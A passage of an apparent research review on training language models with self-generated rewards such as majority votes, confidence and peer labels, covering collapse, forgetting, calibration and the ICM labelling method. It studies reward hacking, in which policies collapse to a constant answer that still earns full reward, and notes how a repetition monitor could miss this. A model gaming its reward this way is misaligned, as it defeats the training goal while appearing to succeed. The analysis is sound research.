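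The theory was worse at predicting which ordinary networks would fail. Predictions from the untrained policy's gradients matched the outcome 71% of the time, no better than always predicting collapse. One network that should have been safe collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried rewarding the policy for balancing its answers between + and −. That kept the network from always giving the same answer, but accuracy still fell to chance because it settled on a different pattern unrelated to the task. A monitor that only checks for repeated answers could miss this kind of collapse.

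Ding's account fits several results that sharpening alone doesn't explain, including a single answer to every problem and a threshold in the number of problems. It also fits the stability of stored labels, since a shift in v can't change them. It fits the effect of rollouts less well. In Ding's model, more rollouts per problem raise the threshold, whereas He and colleagues found that more rollouts brought collapse sooner. These results point in opposite directions but don't strictly contradict each other, because Ding measured whether a run eventually collapsed and He and colleagues measured when. Ding tested no pretrained language model, so the explanation is still a promising hypothesis.

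### Why wrong votes can still give useful updates

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) uses the same coupling to explain the early gains. Each update adds up the gradients from every problem in the batch. On the Qwen3 and Llama models they tested, with batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore does little harm by itself, but many wrong labels can do harm if they push the model in the same direction.

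They split the majority-vote update into a part that points the same way as the update from true answers and a part at right angles to it. Let R be the size of the second part relative to the true-answer update. Then

R² = ε · (sₑ²/s_g²) · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them whose majority answer is wrong. sₑ is the typical size of the error that a wrong label causes, and s_g is the typical size of a true-answer gradient. ρₑ measures how closely the errors align across problems, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-answer gradients.

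A larger batch averages out unrelated errors but not shared ones. For example, when 40% of the votes are wrong, the two sizes are equal, and ρ_g is 0.02, R depends on how closely the errors line up. If they don't line up at all, R is 0.26 for a batch of 256 problems and 0.03 for a batch a hundred times larger. If they line up as closely as the true gradients do, R is 0.45 for the smaller batch and 0.40 for the larger one.

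In the five models measured, the errors from majority voting were no more aligned than the gradients of a random reward. After correction for sampling noise, the majority-vote and true-answer updates pointed in the same direction, to within measurement error. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. The combined update still made the right answer more likely on 82% of them, at least for a small step.

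A comparison of random and patterned reward errors, using responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, supports this account. When Wilson and colleagues reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, the expected update kept its direction. When they instead chose which 20% to reverse by a rule based on response length, the cosine between the expected update and the true one fell to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction. The cosine was negative when they reversed about 30% by this rule. The error rate of a self-made reward is therefore a poor guide to its safety unless we also know whether the errors share a pattern.

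Confidence rewards share a pattern, because they favor confident-sounding responses on every problem. For Intuitor's reward, the cosine was 0.90 on the same responses, or 0.97 after correcting for length. The corrected cosine stayed between 0.94 and 0.97 on Qwen models but was only 0.76 to 0.79 on two instruction-tuned Llama models.

The useful updates also helped on new problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult test problems. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On the full test of 500 problems, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote training, and to 84.5% with training on the true answers.

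If single updates are so similar, small differences must build up over time. Wilson and colleagues compared the errors at nine steps of the majority-vote run and found them slightly aligned, with an average cosine of 0.03, versus 0.001 for a random reward. The sum of the errors grew a little faster than it would have if their directions were random. This might be the beginning of the shared bias in Ding's theory, but the published results stop at step 20, well before any collapse. The natural next experiment is to follow these gradients through a full collapse.

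### Labels from a second model

If the danger comes from a policy changing its own labels, another model could supply the labels instead. In *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026), two models train at the same time without sharing parameters. Each model answers every problem several times, and its majority answer becomes the other model's label for that problem.

They analyze a single problem and treat all wrong answers as one. Let p be the probability of the right answer. When a model uses its own votes, p moves to 1 if it starts above one half and to 0 if it starts below. One half is an unstable balance point, so even a tiny disturbance sends p one way or the other. With two models, A and B, the equations become

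dp_A/dt = q(p_A) · [2V(p_B) − 1]

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) · [2V(p_A) − 1]

V is the probability that a majority vote is right, and q is a positive number that sets the speed. Model A improves whenever B's vote is more likely right than wrong, even if A is usually wrong. With equal learning rates, both models reach the right answer if p_A + p_B starts above 1 and a wrong one if it starts below 1.

Suppose model A starts with a 0.9 probability of answering correctly on half the problems and 0.2 on the rest, while model B has the opposite strengths. Trained alone, each model ends with 50% accuracy. Trained together, both solve every problem, because 0.9 + 0.2 is greater than 1. But peer labels can also do damage. If A starts at 0.6 and B at 0.3, A would reach the right answer alone, but together they both reach a wrong one. If the starting probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, average accuracy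 would be 50% with either method. The benefit of peer labels therefore depends on models being more confident when they're right than when they're wrong.

The boundary of one half is also too high for questions with many possible answers, because the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

Yang and colleagues paired Qwen2.5 models with Llama models and trained them on mathematics. The table gives the average score on seven tests of mathematics, coding and science. The Co-RL column shows results for Co-RL+, a version in which one model of each pair sees reworded questions.

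| Model | Before training | Majority vote | RENT | Intuitor | Co-RL | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 44.9 | 45.6 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 56.3 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 38.7 | 43.1 | 38.6 | 39.7 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.7 | 46.1 | 44.7 | 44.8 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL scored slightly higher than training on the true answers, but the comparison isn't quite equal because Co-RL trains two models and uses new versions of the questions written by DeepSeek-R1.

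Stability is the more important result. In a long training run, majority-vote training collapsed while Co-RL stayed stable. By the end, both models in the pair scored about 22 percentage points higher on a mathematics test with Co-RL than with majority-vote training. Qwen2.5-7B gave excessively long responses when trained with either RENT or Intuitor, so self-certainty isn't always as stable as it was in He and colleagues' experiments.

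Pairs from different model families did better than two copies of the same model. Before training, exactly one model was right on 29% to 31% of problems in mixed pairs and 19% to 25% in identical pairs. Pairs that agreed less at the end of training tended to have larger gains.

In this report's terms, the second model is an outside signal, so Co-RL isn't evidence that a model can safely train on its own judgment. Co-RL also doesn't eliminate the constant-answer hack, because if both models always answered 1, each would still give the other full reward. Separate training only makes it less likely that both will drift to the same answer.

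### Do the gains come from the reward or the model?

Results in the Co-RL comparison also depended on the model. RENT and Intuitor raised the average by 2.8 to 6.3 points on the Qwen models, but by no more than 1 point on the Llama models. This matches Wilson and colleagues' gradient results. In both studies, however, the Llama models had already learned to follow instructions and most of the Qwen models hadn't, so the difference may come from that earlier training rather than the model family. Training with true answers also helped the two Llama models less.

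Two papers from 2025 give further reason to doubt that early gains come from information in the reward. *Spurious Rewards* found that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. *No Free Lunch*, a study of internal feedback, attributes the early gains to learning the right output format and the later decline to a loss of uncertain transitional words, which help the model reason. If that's right, internal rewards mostly bring out behavior that other training could too, and an early rise in accuracy doesn't show that the model's judgments were good.

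This probably explains part of the gains but not all of them. A model can learn format without correct labels, which fits the improvement after training on 32 wrong majority answers. But in Wilson and colleagues' measurements, majority voting consistently pushed the model toward right answers, while a random reward did not. *No Free Lunch*'s account of the decline also faces an objection from He and colleagues. If a loss of uncertainty were the cause, models that start with more of it should last longer, but the base models in their comparison started with more and collapsed sooner than versions fine-tuned on worked examples.

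The models differed widely. Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a fine-tuned reasoning model from the same family, kept its reward accuracy above 80%. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version improved before collapsing. Larger size didn't help, as Qwen3-4B-Base collapsed earlier than the 1.7-billion-parameter version.

He and colleagues use these differences to test which model to train. Their measure, the Model Collapse Step, is the number of majority-vote training steps before reward accuracy falls below 1%. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, it ranged from 14 to 195 for seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on true answers. Testing all seven models used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for full training runs.

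The idea is useful, but the evidence is limited. Three of the models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted at least 112 steps, so a general difference between these two groups could explain much of the correlation. The test also needs true answers, contrary to what He and colleagues say, because their definition uses reward accuracy, which compares the majority reward with the true one. A version without labels would have to detect collapse another way, such as by a sudden rise in the majority reward, and they don't test whether that would rank the models in the same order.

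## Does the damage reach knowledge outside the training task?

A model that answers 1 to every mathematics problem scores close to zero on them, but it might still be able to write code or answer history questions. Most of the evidence so far on unrelated abilities comes from models that hadn't collapsed. Dromedary-2 kept nearly all the abilities its developers tested, while the self-rewarding Llama 2 model lost a few points on most of its nine benchmarks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tested the same model before and after a collapse.

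### One model before and after a collapse

Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on about 14,100 English problems from DAPO, with self-certainty, token-level entropy or the majority vote as the reward. All three runs improved at first and then collapsed.

Three of the tests were outside mathematics. LiveCodeBench tests whether a model can write working programs, and CRUX tests whether it can work out what short programs do. MMLU-Pro is a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. The table shows each score before and after the collapse.

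| Test | Untrained model | Self-certainty | Entropy | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 71.2 | 68.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 | 73.4 → 2.8 |
| GSM8K | 26.15 | 44.81 → 3.34 | 82.79 → 2.35 | 64.06 → 4.85 |
| LiveCodeBench | 11.00 | 25.88 → 14.22 | 26.35 → 18.60 | 26.16 → 24.36 |
| CRUX | 38.88 | 50.12 → 8.12 | 50.75 → 31.75 | 53.00 → 52.75 |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.23 | 48.84 → 29.71 | 50.22 → 28.13 | 51.06 → 50.19 |

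The models failed almost completely at mathematics with every reward, but their results on the other tests depended heavily on which reward they had trained on. MMLU-Pro scores fell by 19 points with self-certainty, 22 with entropy, and less than 1 with the majority vote. Even after its collapse, the majority-vote model scored higher than the untrained model on MMLU-Pro and both coding tests.

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how each model had learned to earn its reward. One of their example problems is to write 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) as a fraction in lowest terms and then add its numerator and denominator. The fraction is 109/33, so the answer is 142.

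- The majority-vote model works out 142 correctly, then gives 0 as its final answer.
- The entropy model reaches 109/33, but then keeps simplifying a "next fraction" that isn't in the question until it runs out of space.
- The self-certainty model never starts on the problem. It writes section after section about the need to understand mathematics.

Repeated text is easy to predict, so it earns a high confidence reward. A model can repeat itself in any subject, and the habit spreads to coding and general questions. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, which the model writes in a marked box. The coding tests and MMLU-Pro don't use that box, so the majority-vote model's habit of putting 0 in it does little harm there. On one CRUX question, the two confidence-trained models again repeated themselves, while the majority-vote model reasoned coherently and answered correctly.

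The explanation fits the scores and the sample outputs, but the comparison covers only one model and one training set. Majority-vote collapse can also be more severe. Shafayat and colleagues' model answered every question with meaningless text followed by the same final answer, and a model in that state might do much worse on MMLU-Pro.

### Correct answers can also cost knowledge

The evidence suggests that the reward caused the large losses. The same model scored 55.35 on MMLU-Pro after training on the same problems with true answers, so training only on mathematics can't explain a fall below 30.

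Smaller losses are another matter. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH dataset, with these results:

| Reward | MATH500 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4 | 44.76 |
| True answers | 76.4 | 41.12 |
| Self-certainty | 72.8 | 43.30 |
| Entropy | 72.2 | 42.79 |
| Majority vote | 74.4 | 43.35 |

All four rewards lowered the MMLU-Pro score, and the reward based on true answers lowered it most. Some of the loss evidently comes from training on mathematics alone rather than from the self-made rewards.

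This doesn't mean that self-made rewards protect knowledge, because the model trained on true answers also gained the most in mathematics and may have changed more overall. With 12,032 questions, the sampling error of a single score is about half a point, which is too small to explain a drop of 3.6 points. But a second training run might have produced a different score, and Zhang and colleagues give only one score per setting and don't report how much scores vary between runs.

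Of the six models trained on MATH, all but Qwen2.5-7B improved on MMLU-Pro with each of the three self-made rewards. Qwen3-8B-Base, for example, rose from 52.92 to between 54.17 and 56.93, depending on the reward. Training with true answers raised it to 57.11.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved on MMLU-Pro but got worse on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its IFEval score fell from 57.32 to 47.51 with true answers and 47.96 with majority votes, but only to about 55 with the two confidence rewards. True answers and majority votes probably had such similar results because they give the same reward whenever the vote is right. Llama was the only one of the six models that had already learned to follow instructions, so it had more of this ability to lose. The Qwen models mostly improved slightly.

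### Why reinforcement learning usually forgets little

*RL's Razor* helps explain why training can change mathematics scores so much and leave other abilities nearly intact. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, either by reinforcement learning with a reward for success or by imitation of fixed examples. They then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and barely changed the benchmark scores. Imitation could improve performance on the new task as much, but the benchmark scores then fell sharply.

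A simple curve based on the KL divergence from the starting model explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network, it explained 96%, while measures of weight change explained at most 58%.

The small network first learned to classify digits and clothing, then trained only on telling odd digits from even ones. This task has many correct solutions, because the network can label an even digit with any even number. The researchers calculated which labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model, and trained the network to imitate them. It forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to protect old abilities mainly because it keeps the network close to the starting model.

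With a reward of 1 or 0, there is a simple formula for how far a policy has to move. The closest policy that always earns the reward keeps the starting model's rewarded answers, in their original proportions, and drops the rest. Its divergence is

KL(π* ‖ π₀) = −log p

where p is the probability that the starting model's answer earns the reward. If p is 0.4, the divergence is only 0.92. If p is one in a million, it is 13.8. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the closest such policy the model can represent.

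The formula doesn't depend on whether the rewarded answer is correct. If a wrong majority answer starts with a probability of 40%, the policy has to move just as far to adopt it as to adopt a correct answer with the same starting probability. A self-made reward can therefore amplify an error without causing much forgetting. But this result assumes a fixed reward. When the labels change with the policy, training can gradually lead the policy to answers that were extremely rare at the start.

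*RL's Razor* used rewards based on real success, so applying its finding to self-made rewards is an inference. The finding fits the damage from the confidence rewards, since the starting model would rarely produce pages of repetition. It fits the majority-vote collapse less well. If the starting model has just derived 142 and would put 0 in the box once in a million times, always writing 0 adds 13.8 to the KL divergence, although only one token has changed and the model may do everything else as before. A problem can also be hard to detect from KL, which was only about twice as large in He and colleagues' collapsing runs on 512 problems as in their stable runs on 32.

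*Retaining by Doing* shows that training a model on its own answers isn't always safe. The researchers collected correct answers from the starting model once and then fine-tuned it on them, which caused severe forgetting. When they collected new answers at the start of each pass, the model forgot little or nothing and learned the task at least about as well as it did by imitating a larger model. The KL penalty made almost no difference in most of their reinforcement learning runs.

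These experiments also used true correctness to select the answers. Still, they suggest that a self-training method should keep sampling new answers, even if it keeps its labels fixed. Shafayat and colleagues' stored-label run sampled new answers and kept its labels fixed, and its training was much more stable, although stored labels can't improve as the model does.

### A teacher that changes slowly

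Zhang and colleagues tried to get labels that improve without letting the policy rewrite them quickly. Their method, Co-rewarding-II, uses a second copy of the model as a teacher:

1. The policy and the teacher each write eight answers to a problem.
2. The teacher's most common answer becomes the label.
3. The policy earns a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label, and 0 otherwise.
4. The program moves the teacher's weights slightly toward the policy's.

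If θ stands for the policy's weights and θ̃ for the teacher's, step 4 is

θ̃ ← αθ̃ + (1 − α)θ

The value of α rises from 0.99 to 0.9999 during training. The teacher therefore moves 1% of the way toward the policy at each early step and 0.01% at each late one. After 300 steps, the original weights still make up about a fifth of the teacher's weights.

The delay makes the constant-answer hack much harder to find. If the policy starts answering 0 to everything, it earns a reward only on problems where the teacher's majority answer is also 0. On the other problems, training pushes it back toward the teacher's answers. The delay might not prevent a slow drift that affects both copies.

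On Qwen3-4B-Base, the accuracy of the teacher's labels rose steadily. Label accuracy stayed near 25% with a teacher that never changed, and rose briefly before falling to almost zero with ordinary majority voting.

Co-rewarding-II remained stable on every model and dataset in the study. With this method, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on DAPO scored 77.8 on MATH500 and 52.83 on MMLU-Pro. These scores were higher than those of all three simpler rewards before they collapsed, but lower than the 83.6 and 55.35 from training with true answers. Qwen3-8B-Base scored 94.01 on GSM8K when the teacher was updated, compared with 88.40 when it stayed fixed.

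However, the DAPO runs covered only about three passes through the data. The best-tuned majority-vote run in He et al. lasted about four passes before it collapsed, so we don't know whether the slow teacher prevents collapse or only delays it.

Another version, Co-rewarding-I, has no separate teacher. The larger Qwen3-32B rewords each problem, and the majority answer to one wording becomes the label for the other. This version still collapsed on DAPO, even though the larger model provides an outside signal.

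Stable training didn't always preserve general knowledge either. After training on MATH with Co-rewarding-II, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 44.76 to 37.45 on MMLU-Pro, about twice its drop after training with true answers. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 32.50 to 30.79, although it had improved with all three simpler rewards. On MMLU-Pro, the method preserved general ability in the Qwen3 and Llama models, as Zhang and colleagues claim, but not in these two. Their claim also covers instruction following, but Llama's IFEval score fell from 57.32 to 49.90 after the same training.

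The published results don't explain why the two Qwen2.5 models lost ground on MMLU-Pro. The larger model's loss can't come from learning more mathematics, since its MATH500 score of 73.6 was similar to the scores from the simpler rewards. The smaller model also had the best scores of any version on both coding tests, which doesn't seem to fit general forgetting. The answer format may be part of the problem, since training requires a boxed answer and a grader written for a different format could mark a correct boxed letter as wrong. No published results test this explanation, but it shows why a lower score doesn't necessarily mean lost knowledge.

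### Is the knowledge gone, or does the model not use it?

The scores before training suggest that a benchmark can badly underestimate a model's knowledge. Untrained Qwen3-4B-Base solved 71% of the competition problems in MATH500 but only 26% of the much easier school word problems in GSM8K. Training with the slow teacher then raised the GSM8K score to 92% without using any correct answers. The model must already have been able to do most of the arithmetic, and presumably lost marks because of how it presented or ended its answers. Training could also lower a score by changing how a model responds, even if its knowledge is intact.

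Researchers use the term spurious forgetting when a model seems to have lost an ability that it still has. *Retaining by Doing* cites earlier studies in which a little retraining restored abilities that seemed lost. It also cites work suggesting that a fine-tuned model may misidentify the task it is given, so a carefully chosen prompt can restore the ability.

Three kinds of test could separate lost knowledge from unused knowledge in a collapsed model:

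- **Changing the prompt.** Researchers could ask for the answer in a different format, or grade the reasoning instead of the final box. If the score recovers, the knowledge was there.
- **Retraining briefly.** They could fine-tune the model on a few ordinary examples that don't contain the tested facts. Fast recovery would suggest that the model had only stopped using what it knew.
- **Probing.** They could train a small classifier to read the answer from the model's internal activations. This can show that the information is present, but not that the model can use it.

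Zhang and colleagues don't report such tests on their collapsed models, but MMLU-Pro comes close to the first one for the model trained with the majority vote. It includes questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering, and doesn't require a boxed answer. Before the collapse, the model got 64% of the mathematics questions right. If it had forgotten its mathematics, its overall score should have fallen by several points instead of 0.87. The knowledge therefore seems to have survived, even though the collapsed model solved only 14 of the 500 MATH500 problems.

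The evidence is less clear for the confidence rewards. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing would give a score of about 10%. Both collapsed models scored almost three times that, so they had clearly kept some knowledge. They may have kept much more, because an answer that degenerates into repetition scores zero even if the model knows the material. For example, the entropy model's solution to the fraction problem contains the correct value. But the self-certainty model never began the calculation, so its answer can't show whether it still had the ability.

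A short period of training may restore a model that has only picked up a bad habit, but if the model has lost facts, the developer needs to return to an earlier version or teach it those facts again.

### Fewer kinds of answers

Sharpening could do subtler damage than either of these. A model might give its usual answer more reliably but stop producing the rare attempts that solve difficult problems. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If each answer has a probability p of being right, then

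pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model solves one problem 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, for an average accuracy of 32.5%. If sharpening changes those rates to 99% and 0.1%, average accuracy rises to about 50%, but the chance of solving the second problem at least once in 64 attempts (pass@64) falls from 96% to 6%.

Zhang and colleagues measured both quantities for models trained, without answers, on the 83 AMC competition problems later used to test them. The table gives the average accuracy of 64 answers, followed by pass@64.

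| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.32 / 75.90 | 20.97 / 86.75 |
| Self-certainty | 39.95 / 87.95 | 49.55 / 89.16 |
| Entropy | 39.34 / 81.93 | 50.23 / 89.16 |
| Majority vote | 44.35 / 85.54 | 51.36 / 85.54 |
| Co-rewarding-I | 45.76 / 73.49 | 53.58 / 84.34 |
| Co-rewarding-II | 41.64 / 87.95 | 49.28 / 91.57 |

Average accuracy more than doubled in every case, but pass@64 changed much less. With the majority vote, Qwen3-8B-Base went from 72 problems solved at least once to 71, as we would expect if training mostly made existing solutions more frequent. Qwen2.5-7B solved eight more problems than before, so training didn't simply narrow the range of problems it could solve. Co-rewarding-I had the highest average accuracy and the lowest pass@64 on both models. That fits a trade-off between reliability and variety, although its pass@64 differed from the untrained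 model's by only two problems in each case.

These results are mildly reassuring about variety, but the conditions were favorable. He and colleagues found collapse least likely when training on a small set, and 64 attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of very rare solutions. A model that has collapsed to a constant answer would have almost no variety left, even if its pass@64 had been high earlier.

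He et al. ask whether training on majority votes improves a model's capability or only its consistency. They cite the experiment in which a trained model's single attempts beat the untrained model's vote across 1,024 samples. More votes wouldn't have closed the gap, because the accuracy of the larger model's vote rose only from 49.2% with 32 samples to 50.8% with 1,024. They conclude that the trained model can solve a broader range of problems.

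That result doesn't establish that training extended the range of problems the model can solve. Suppose the untrained model gives the right answer to a problem 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. With enough samples, its majority vote is always wrong, but 64 attempts will almost certainly include the right answer. If training on other problems makes the right answer the most common one, the trained model will beat the old vote without solving any problem the untrained model couldn't. The result does show that training did more than copy the original majority answers. Showing that it extended the model's range would require comparing pass@k before and after training on more than 30 problems, preferably ones the model hadn't trained on.

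### What the benchmarks don't measure

MMLU-Pro is the main evidence about general knowledge here, but many of its questions also test calculation. When Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on DAPO, using true answers as the reward beat using self-certainty by 13.8 points in chemistry and 10.4 in mathematics, but by only 1.9 in law and 0.7 in health. So the gains from better training seem to come largely from reasoning. A rise in the overall score could hide a small loss of facts. The untrained models' scores by subject would help to reveal such a loss, but Zhang and colleagues don't give them.

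The loss of rare facts is especially easy to miss. Multiple-choice tests measure whether a model can recognize an answer, but Davidson and colleagues found that models lose the ability to produce a fact well before they lose the ability to recognize it. A few thousand exam questions also cover very little of what a model learns from the web. A better test would require the model to produce obscure names, dates and places without answer options, both before and after training.

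Internal rewards are also likely to damage a model's calibration, which accuracy doesn't measure. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Internal rewards raise confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 40% of the time on a set of problems, and that answer is right on 40% of them. Its confidence is accurate. After training on an internal reward, it may give the same answers 99% of the time and still be right on only 40% of the problems. Its score stays at about 40% or even rises, but users can no longer tell which answers to doubt by asking the same question repeatedly.

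Neither *RL's Razor* nor *Co-rewarding* tests whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. *Retaining by Doing* includes two safety datasets because fine-tuning often erodes safe behavior, but its main measure averages them with other tasks, so stable scores elsewhere could partly hide a drop in safety. Its rewards also came from correct answers rather than the model's own judgments. Llama's loss of almost 10 points in following instructions gives some reason for concern, since models also learn to refuse harmful requests mostly after pretraining. That loss happened with both true answers and majority votes, so safety would still need separate testing even with a perfect answer key for mathematics.

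## Internal Coherence Maximization: labels chosen for consistency

In the training runs that collapsed, the policy could change the labels that rewarded it. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) separates labelling from training with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM first searches for a good set of labels while the pretrained model's weights stay fixed, then trains the model on them.

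ICM handles yes-or-no judgments, such as whether a claim is true or whether answer A is better than answer B. It searches for labels that don't contradict each other and that the pretrained model can predict from one another. These labels are meant to reflect a concept the model learned in pretraining, such as truth.

### How the search works

Let D be a set of examples xᵢ with labels yᵢ. ICM scores the whole set:

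U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples) − I(D)

P is the probability that the pretrained model gives to a label when its prompt contains the other examples and their labels. Wen and colleagues call this sum mutual predictability. I(D) counts contradictions, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Two labels contradict each other if they mark different answers to the same question as true, or if they rate A above B and B above A.

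Without rules, the search can settle on a trivial solution that gives every example the same label, since this also makes each label easy to predict. This almost always happened on pairs of chatbot answers, but rarely on questions about common misconceptions.

No computer could try every combination of labels for 2,000 examples, so ICM builds the set step by step:

1. The program picks about eight examples and labels them at random.
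2. It draws another example, favoring ones that share a rule with examples it has already labelled. It can also return to a labelled example and correct an earlier mistake.
3. The model gives this example the label it finds most likely, given all the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, the program tries every permitted combination for the two examples and keeps the one with the highest score.
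5. If the change raises U, the program accepts it. If the change lowers U by d, the program accepts it with probability e^(−d/T).

T starts at 10 and falls to 10/(1 + 0.99 log n) at step n. A change that lowers U by 5 has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and a 6% chance at step 100. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor set of labels.

Step 4 probably removes more contradictions than the penalty in U does. α usually starts at 50, and the formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. One contradiction therefore lowers U only as much as a drop of 0.04 in the total log-probability would. This fits the researchers' observation that maximizing U alone left many contradictions.

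### Four claims, and a wrong labelling that fits

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (programs that check whether code works) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Claims 1 and 2 must have opposite labels, and so must claims 3 and 4. Four of the 16 possible labellings satisfy these rules. The correct one is False, True, False, True. Its exact reverse also satisfies them, and it follows an equally simple principle in which "harmless" means "harmful".

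Only the pretrained model can rule out the reversed labels. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the labels following the ordinary meaning of "harmless" and 10% to their following the reversed meaning. Suppose also that each pair of claims fits whichever meaning applies 95% of the time. In the table, the model predicts each label only from the other pair, because a claim's opposite would reveal its label.

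| Labels of claims 1 to 4 | Mutual predictability | Probability of the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| False, True, False, True | −0.23 | 81% |
| True, False, True, False | −1.66 | 9% |
| False, True, True, False | −7.95 | 5% |
| True, False, False, True | −7.95 | 5% |

The correct labelling scores higher on mutual predictability, but its lead depends on having few examples. With many reversed pairs in the prompt, the model would infer the reversed meaning and predict each remaining label about 95% of the time, just as it would with correct labels. In this example, the lead shrinks from 1.43 with two pairs to 0.14 with three. The whole set of correct labels is still about nine times as probable as the reversed set, but ICM doesn't use that probability.

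With a large dataset, excluding the reversed labelling may therefore depend heavily on the search. A few random labels at the start give the model little evidence about which meaning applies, so it falls back on the ordinary one. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on TruthfulQA fell only moderately. But starting from the model's own expectations does not help if the model expects the false view.

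### Results on four tasks

The researchers used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model for GSM8K and the 70-billion-parameter one for the other tasks. They turned each task into true-or-false claims. For GSM8K, the model judges whether a worked solution is correct. For Alpaca, a collection of chatbot requests, it judges which of two answers is more helpful and harmless. In the last task, it guesses which of two blog posts a man wrote.

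The table gives accuracy in percent. In the last three columns, the model had trained on labels from the source named.

| Task | No examples or training | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Dataset labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K solutions | 48 | 77.0 | 75.1 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 90.9 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca preferences | 50 | 68.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Author's gender | about 65 | 79.7 | 77.0 | 80.5 |

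The dataset labels are correct answers, except in Alpaca, where each comes from a single human rater. ICM nearly matched the correct labels. On Alpaca, where the test labels came from a majority of four people, ICM agreed with the test labels better than the single raters' labels did.

Guessing an author's gender is the test case for tasks that models do better than people. Five hired annotators were right only about 60% of the time, compared with 80% for ICM. Training on the annotators' labels would have taught the model their mistakes, so this is good evidence that a model's own labels can beat human ones when the model already has the skill.

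Wen and colleagues also corrupted correct labels at random until they were only as accurate as ICM's. ICM's labels still worked much better as examples in a prompt. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's understanding of the task. Random errors can affect easy examples and make the task unclear, whereas ICM's errors are probably mostly on examples that are hard for the model.

### A version for long inputs, and a weaker claim

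ICM has to fit all the labelled examples into one prompt, so it can't handle long inputs. For assistant training data, where one example can take thousands of tokens, the researchers replaced the examples in the prompt with fine-tuning:

1. The model labels the whole dataset. Where labels contradict each other, the program keeps the most confident one and changes the others to fit.
2. The program splits the data at random into several parts, called folds, and keeps examples that share a rule in the same fold.
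3. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on all the other folds and has that copy relabel the held-out one.
4. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them and returns to step 2.

Keeping opposite claims together prevents one from revealing the other's label, the problem that the table of four claims avoided.

The original version of *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, from June 2025, made stronger claims about commercial models than a later version did. In the original, ICM labelled 6,000 preference examples to train a reward model based on Claude 3 Haiku. This model labelled the rest of a set of nearly 400,000 examples, which was used to train the final reward model. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, a test of reward models, against 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the final reward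 model won 60% of comparisons against its human-supervised counterpart.

The later version uses Claude 4 Sonnet, 5,000 preference pairs and the fold method. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the one trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, rather than people, judged both.

ICM's results were less favorable when the reward models themselves were evaluated. With 5,000 pairs, ICM labels produced a slightly better reward model than human labels for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but a worse one for Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult parts of RewardBench, Sonnet reached 66% with human labels, while most of the other reward models were close to guessing. If self-labelling becomes more useful as models improve, the stronger model should gain less from human labels, but here it gained more. Wen and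 colleagues still expect ICM to outperform human labels for future models with broad superhuman abilities, but this comparison doesn't support that.

These results give little evidence about whether training erodes a model's capabilities. The lower scores on mathematics and code come from a comparison with another trained assistant, not with the model before training, and the published comparisons don't cover unrelated abilities.

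### How much of the gain comes from ICM?

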